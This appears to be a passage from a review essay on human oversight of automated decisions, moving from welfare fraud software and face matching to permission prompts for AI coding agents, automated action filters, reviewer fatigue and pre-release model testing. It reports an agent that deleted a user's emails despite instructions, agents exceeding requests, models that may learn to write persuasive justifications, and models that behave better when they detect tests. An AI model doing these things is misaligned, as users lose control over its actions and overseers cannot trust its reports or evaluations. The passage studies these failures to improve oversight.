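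For example, an agency might consider fraud software unacceptable because it would wrongly stop the benefits of 800 out of 10,000 families. The agency then assumes that human reviewers would catch 90% of these errors, so it buys the software and expects only 80 families to lose their benefits wrongly. If the reviewers catch only a quarter of the errors, about the rate in Hua and colleagues' experiment with face pairs, 600 families wrongly lose their benefits. The reviewers protect 200 families, but the agency would not have bought the software without them.

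It is difficult to show how often this happens. Institutions cite human review in their defence, as Fargo's police chief, UnitedHealth and the Israeli military all did, but they might have adopted the same systems without a reviewer, especially to save money.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could not adopt the system without democratic approval.

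Reviewers do catch some errors. Hotline workers in Allegheny County declined to investigate 43% of the families whom faulty scores had wrongly labelled "mandatory" cases. That result is a good reason to reject the general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. It also fits Green's proposal, since the county could have tested its workers with deliberately wrong scores before launch.

Human review also keeps someone answerable. Alain Vizcay Osorio could sue over a face match in Kentucky because a detective was responsible for the arrest, and a court can ask the detective what he knew. But the detective may be the only one held responsible. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash, because the person nearest the machine takes the blame and protects the machine and whoever chose it. A law could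 prevent this by also holding the agency responsible for the reviewer's workload and the information the reviewer is given.

Human review can also give people a way to appeal. Most of the people in the Dutch childcare sample who objected or asked for a revision got what they wanted. A reviewer who hears an appeal has an advantage over one who checks the file beforehand, because the person appealing may supply evidence that neither the software nor the agency had. This is a strong argument for having a human who answers complaints and can suspend the decision in the meantime, but a much weaker one for requiring a human to sign every decision.

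Green's alternative also has drawbacks. Testing takes time, and a city council may approve a bad system after reading a polished report. The older process may also be worse than the new one. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied made worse decisions than the algorithm, but nobody had asked for evidence that those judges decided well before letting them decide. A fair test would compare the new process, including its reviewers, with the one it replaces.

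### Conditions for useful review

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a position between Green and his critics. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts four conditions from a 2024 paper by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. Each was missing in at least one real case:

| What the reviewer needs | A case where it was missing |
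|---|---|
| A way to intervene | In Baltimore County, reviewers reportedly cancelled a gun alert, but the police came anyway |
| Relevant information | Dutch benefits officials did not know why the model had selected a file |
| Freedom to disagree | Some managers in Polish job centres discouraged or prohibited staff from overriding a system that sorted unemployed people into categories |
| The right aims | Australian staff processed Robodebt notices under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy |

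The condition about aims is probably the hardest to write into law. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals took part in experiments on hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from one that was not, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. Even a conscientious reviewer may therefore let an error through if it benefits the employer.

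Meeting all four conditions does not guarantee good review. The radiologists who rated mammograms could see the images, were free to disagree and had good reason to want the right answer, yet even the most experienced often gave wrong ratings when the suggestion was wrong. Someone still has to measure how many errors reviewers catch.

The EDPS recommends Threat Image Projection, a security screening technique in which software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tells the screeners whether they spotted them. An agency could test its reviewers the same way, by planting false fraud flags or false face matches. If reviewers catch about 80% of errors, 60 planted ones are enough to estimate that rate to within roughly ten percentage points. The agency would have to re-examine about 6,000 cases to find 60 natural errors if 1% of the machine's outputs were wrong.

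Like Green, the EDPS warns that relying on a human as the last safeguard can legitimise a defective system, and it recommends institutional checks such as public evaluation and approval before deployment. It also calls for standard ways to measure how well reviewers perform. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective but does not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

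## Human Approval of AI Agents

The EDPS recommended testing reviewers with planted errors, and one software company has already done so with more than a thousand people who were reviewing the actions of an AI agent. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, change files and send messages. Many agents pause before an action that could do harm until a person approves or refuses it. A developer may make this decision dozens or hundreds of times a day.

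### From single steps to whole classes

When a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, the model proposes an action, such as running a script. The program around the model checks the proposal against a list of rules, which may allow the action, block it or require the user's consent. If consent is required, the user sees the command and decides whether to let it run. Claude Code, a coding agent, originally required consent by default for every typed command and every file change, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

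The rules work only because the program enforces them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent in plain words to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

Approving every step is slow. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Users can instead approve actions in advance by telling the program not to ask again about a type of command, writing their own rules, or turning off the questions altogether. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed some commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default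 in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

A rule can allow much more than the developer who wrote it intended. A developer tired of approving Python scripts may allow every command that starts Python, but a Python script can delete a folder or send a file to a stranger. The developer sets the rule before knowing which cases it will cover, as an official does when setting a threshold for face matches.

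Users can be just as uninformed when they approve a single action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

Salerno and colleagues also surveyed practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. This is a sensible way to use limited attention if the prompt makes such requests easy to recognise.

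Yan tested whether it is better to decide once, calmly, about a whole class of action than to decide hundreds of times in a hurry. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated day in which an agent proposed 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

| How permission worked | Overreaching actions blocked | Overreaching actions approved when the participant saw a prompt |
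|---|---|---|
| The participant decided on every action | 60% | 40% |
| A model let some actions through and referred the rest | 54% | 46% |
| The participant first set four standing rules | 40% | 67% |

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 standing rules they set, so the rules left most decisions to them. They then approved most of the overreaching actions that came up. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. People who have just set rules may feel protected by them and relax, but the experiment did not test this.

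Participants may also have welcomed some of the "overreach." Among those who decided on every action, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight. Yan recruited extra people for the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment, which weakens the comparison.

### What the approval rates show

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which came out by March 2026. In August, the company reported 97%.

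Neither number measures how carefully people review requests, because even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly everything when few requests are harmful. Many refusals presumably have nothing to do with danger, since a developer may want the agent to try something else. The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret because Anthropic does not explain how it measured either figure, and the models and the users had probably both changed in between.

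Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they do pay attention to some requests. But a plan gives them more to disagree with than a command that lists the files in a folder.

The planted errors are much better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Once per session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

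Developers working on their own projects have more to lose and might do better than the testers, but the testers knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Anthropic also had a reason to welcome the result, because it was about to make an automated check the default. Still, the result would have to be very far off for manual approval to look like a strong safeguard.

Experienced users rely less on approval. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that people switch from approving each step to watching the agent and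 stepping in.

That is plausible, but users don't always interrupt an agent to prevent harm. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Watching also works badly for actions that take effect immediately, since a user who sees an email go out can only stop the next one.

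### A filter in front of the reviewer

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests a day and 10 of them are harmful. The person in charge has time to read 70 properly and approves the rest unread. (This 7% is an assumption about reading. It doesn't follow from the 93% approval rate.) If the person picks the 70 at random and catches 90% of the harmful requests among them, the result is poor. An automated filter that picks the 70 can improve it enormously:

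| How the 70 requests are chosen | Harmful requests among them | Harmful requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| By a filter that finds 8 of the 10 | 8 | 7.2 |

The person reads the same amount in both cases but stops more than eleven times as much harm in one as in the other. If the same person reviewed all 1,000 requests, they would stop only about 1.4 of the 10 harmful ones at the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, and 0.5 at the 5% rate of a long session. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) also argues that, beyond some number of requests, sending a person more of them makes the system less safe.

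The filter also changes where the remaining risk lies. In the example, 2.8 harmful requests still get through. The reviewer misses 0.8 of them, and the filter misses the other 2, which nobody reads. Even a perfect reviewer could stop only 8 of the 10. With the filter in place, training the reviewer better would therefore achieve little, and the filter's own errors matter most.

False alarms also matter, because they affect whether the person has few enough requests to read carefully. The filter in the example wrongly flags 62 of the 990 harmless requests. If it flagged a third of the harmless requests, the person would face almost 340 requests in total and would soon be skimming again.

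Anthropic's filter lets file searches and edits inside the project through without a check, because searches change nothing and edits are easy to review and undo. A language model quickly checks most other actions, then reasons at more length about any that look suspicious. In Anthropic's tests, the filter wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted.

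With 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude harmful actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to overwrite its history.

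In the planted-error study, this kind of filter blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 that the filter had let through, so having them also review whatever it allowed would have raised the total to 943. They caught about 15% of the commands the filter caught but only 5% of those it missed, and a second reviewer adds little when it tends to miss the same cases as the first.

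The programmer Simon Willison agrees that the filter is better than constant prompts, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it. A filter's mistakes can also be more uniform than people's. A tired developer may miss a command that a colleague would catch, but a filter that misclassifies a type of command may let it through for every user.

Unlike the system in the example, Claude Code's automatic mode usually doesn't send blocked actions to a person. The agent looks for another way to do the task, and the program returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. This saves even more human attention, but people see fewer of the filter's decisions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Gomes and McPeak of Cursor, which makes another coding agent, give a similar reason for introducing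 automated review: people who see too many prompts stop reading them.

### The argument that review weakens the reviewer

Automated filters take approval prompts away from people who handle them badly. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents itself makes people worse at overseeing them.

They argue that somebody has to judge an agent's actions while it works, because it can combine its tools in more ways than anyone can test in advance. In practice that person is the user, who also wants the task finished. The user has to follow plans, commands and reasoning that the agent produces faster than a person can read, and so starts approving by habit.

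Over months, the user may also lose the skill needed for good review. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for the rare failure the machine cannot handle. A programmer who has spent two years mostly approving an agent's code may no longer notice its errors.

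If a company treats approvals as a sign of success and trains its models on them, the models may learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and simple plans that leave out complications. These outputs make careful review harder, which leads to more careless approvals and even worse training data.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. The testers' falling catch rate supports the claim about attention, but tiredness within a session is different from a lasting loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues base the claim about lasting loss largely on research into other kinds of automation and AI use, including a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They describe the training loop as a potential problem but do not show that it has happened.

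Mitchell and colleagues also address the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives its user something to evaluate, while an agent requests permission to act, often partway through a plan with many steps. This difference is real, but the experienced users who approve less and interrupt more seem to be adapting, whether or not they are doing it well. Another objection is that better-behaved models will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has shown this yet, and that companies that train models on human approval cannot assume the approval was careful.

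Mitchell and colleagues propose measures including scheduled breaks, regular practice without AI, and planted errors that trigger a break or retraining when a reviewer misses them. They would also separate the reviewer from anyone who benefits when the agent's work goes ahead. That would be a major change for coding agents, whose users nearly always want the work to go ahead. They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data against staff.

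### Answers beyond the reviewer's skill

A developer who reads a dangerous command carefully has a good chance of recognising the danger. But people increasingly give AI systems work that they could not do themselves and may not be able to judge. Researchers working on "scalable oversight" are looking for ways for people, or weaker but trusted AI systems, to supervise systems more capable than they are.

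In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well people do this with little help. In one study, 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They answered, questioned a language model, then answered again. They knew the model was right most of the time, and its own answers were right on exactly three of each participant's four questions.

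Participants were right 55% of the time before they talked to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted all of its answers instead of using their own judgment.

The second study gave people a better chance by having them research each question online for about 20 minutes. The 106 paid freelancers, who saw the model's answers as they worked through 48 questions, were 73 to 74% accurate, and the model was again 75% accurate. Ten other people who did the research without seeing the model's answers scored 73%.

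More worryingly, participants' research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain many true statements. If a legal answer describes four rules correctly but misapplies a fifth, a layperson who looks up the first four will feel reassured.

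A list of research questions written by the model did not help overall. In the first study, half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. This simpler approach made them more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy.

An earlier study had found that people who consulted a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and suggest that this happened on factual questions because participants relied on their own answers when they knew them and deferred to the model when they didn't. This strategy helps only while people know things the model does not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

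The models in these experiments, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are old and much weaker than current ones. Better models make fewer mistakes, but this also makes it harder for a reviewer to be useful. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of a model's wrong answers and wrongly changes 5% of its right ones:

| Model's accuracy | Errors corrected per 100 answers | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
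| 75% | 12.5 | 3.75 | 84% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 4.95 | 95% |

The same reviewer improves the weaker model's work but makes the stronger model's worse. Good models may still be worth reviewing, even with many more false alarms than catches, if a wrongly blocked action only has to be retried while a missed error could wipe a company's database. The reviewer is then a safety check rather than a way to raise average accuracy.

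Some work is easier to check than to do. A developer who could not have written a program can still run it and see whether it gives the right results. But tests cover only what somebody thought to test. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites interviews in which developers who found an agent's code hard to review sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct. An agent may also write good code but do something harmful while writing it, such as copying a password to the wrong place. Researchers know little about whether people who review an agent's code carefully check its actions as carefully.

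### How far the comparison with institutions holds

Approving an agent's command resembles signing an insurance denial or a warrant in several ways:

| Shared problem | In institutions | With AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial | Testers caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts |
| Time pressure | naviHealth set case managers a target for lengths of stay | Careful approval costs developers the speed they wanted |
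| Lost caveats | The Fargo file allegedly did not disclose that the match came from a fake ID | A prompt may show a command without its effects |
| Blame | Fargo's police chief pointed to the prosecutor and the judge | AI companies tell users to check for mistakes |

Even motivated experts struggle with the volume of AI decisions to check. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people from psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found frustrating and ineffective.

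Caveats can disappear especially quickly when one agent delegates work to another. A user may ask an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning copies of the code on her own computer. If the agent tells a second agent to delete the shared copies as well, the second agent receives this as an ordinary instruction from its user, with no sign that the first agent was guessing. March and Simon described this process in offices as uncertainty absorption. Anthropic tries to prevent it by having the filter check instructions when one agent hands them to another.

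People can undo much of what agents do, which gives agents a large advantage over police forces and armies. Anthropic examined almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and judged only 0.8% irreversible. At that rate, a program that asked for consent only before irreversible actions would show 8 prompts in every 1,000 actions, few enough for people to read. However, Anthropic relied on Claude to classify the actions, and Claude could not see everything that happened afterwards. Software developers also keep old versions of their files, but a bank or a hospital may have no equivalent for a payment or a dose. Even when an action is reversible, people have to notice it in time. A developer who discovers after six months that an agent deleted some records may find that the backups are gone too.

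People who approve agents' actions are also much easier to test than people who approve military targets. An army that plants false targets has to make sure that nobody acts on them, while a software company can change the text of one prompt and record what the approver clicks. Companies that depend on these approvers, at least, have little excuse for not knowing their catch rate.

The most troubling difference is that a model may shape what the reviewer sees. A face recognition program produces the same score whoever reads it, but an agent can write the command, the plan and the explanation. If training rewarded approval, the model may have learned to write explanations that people accept. People in institutions can also shape what a reviewer sees. Robert Dillon's lawyers allege that a detective left most of the evidence against the match out of a warrant application. But a company can train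 a model on the reactions of millions of users, far more people than the few judges a detective deals with.

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, gives the example of an agent that reports, "I resolved the merge conflict by keeping the newer version". A reviewer can't tell from this sentence whether it is an honest account or a way to avoid further questions. Lumbroso proposes that agents state what would have changed each important choice. The agent might add that the older version still used a part of the program that no longer exists. The reviewer can check that claim and would have a reason to object if it were false.

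Anthropic's automated filter receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but none of the agent's explanations. The designers left these out to keep the agent from leading the filter to a bad decision. In tests, the filter did worse when it also received the agent's messages and the results of the agent's actions. Human reviewers might also do better if they judged the action before reading the justification, but the tests did not include human reviewers.

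### Releasing a model

A company that has trained a new model must decide whether to release it. Like an arrest or a strike, this is a yes-or-no decision based on evidence that comes in degrees. Staff test how often the model deceives users, ignores limits or helps with dangerous tasks, then compare the results with the company's standards. Executives who did not run the tests may decide from a summary.

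In some ways this decision is easier to review than a permission prompt, because a company releases only a handful of major models a year and reviewers can spend weeks on each. But a delay costs the company money immediately, while other people may bear much of the harm from a bad release, as benefit claimants do when an agency counts only its own losses. Companies have also mostly set their own rules. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and describes most such efforts as voluntary.

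A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, although this doesn't undo any harm the model has already done. It cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. Companies also have options between releasing a model as it is and withholding it. In 2025, several released new models with additional safeguards when they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

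A bad test result can stop a release altogether only if the testers have enough influence to hold back a product the company wants to sell.

Even if a company shelved a model, that would not prove that its process works, just as one override does not prove that a judge is careful. To know what share of faulty models the process catches, outsiders would also need to know how many models with similar faults passed. That number is becoming harder to find because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report, and may behave differently in each.

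Suppose that 20 of 100 candidate models have a serious fault, and that the tests catch 16 of them but wrongly fail 8 of the 80 sound ones. Of the 76 models that pass, 4 are faulty, or about 5%. Now suppose that the faulty models behave better when they detect a test, so the tests catch only 8 of them. Then 84 models pass, and 12 of those are faulty, or about 14%. A company that looked only at its test results would see fewer failures and might conclude that its models had become safer.
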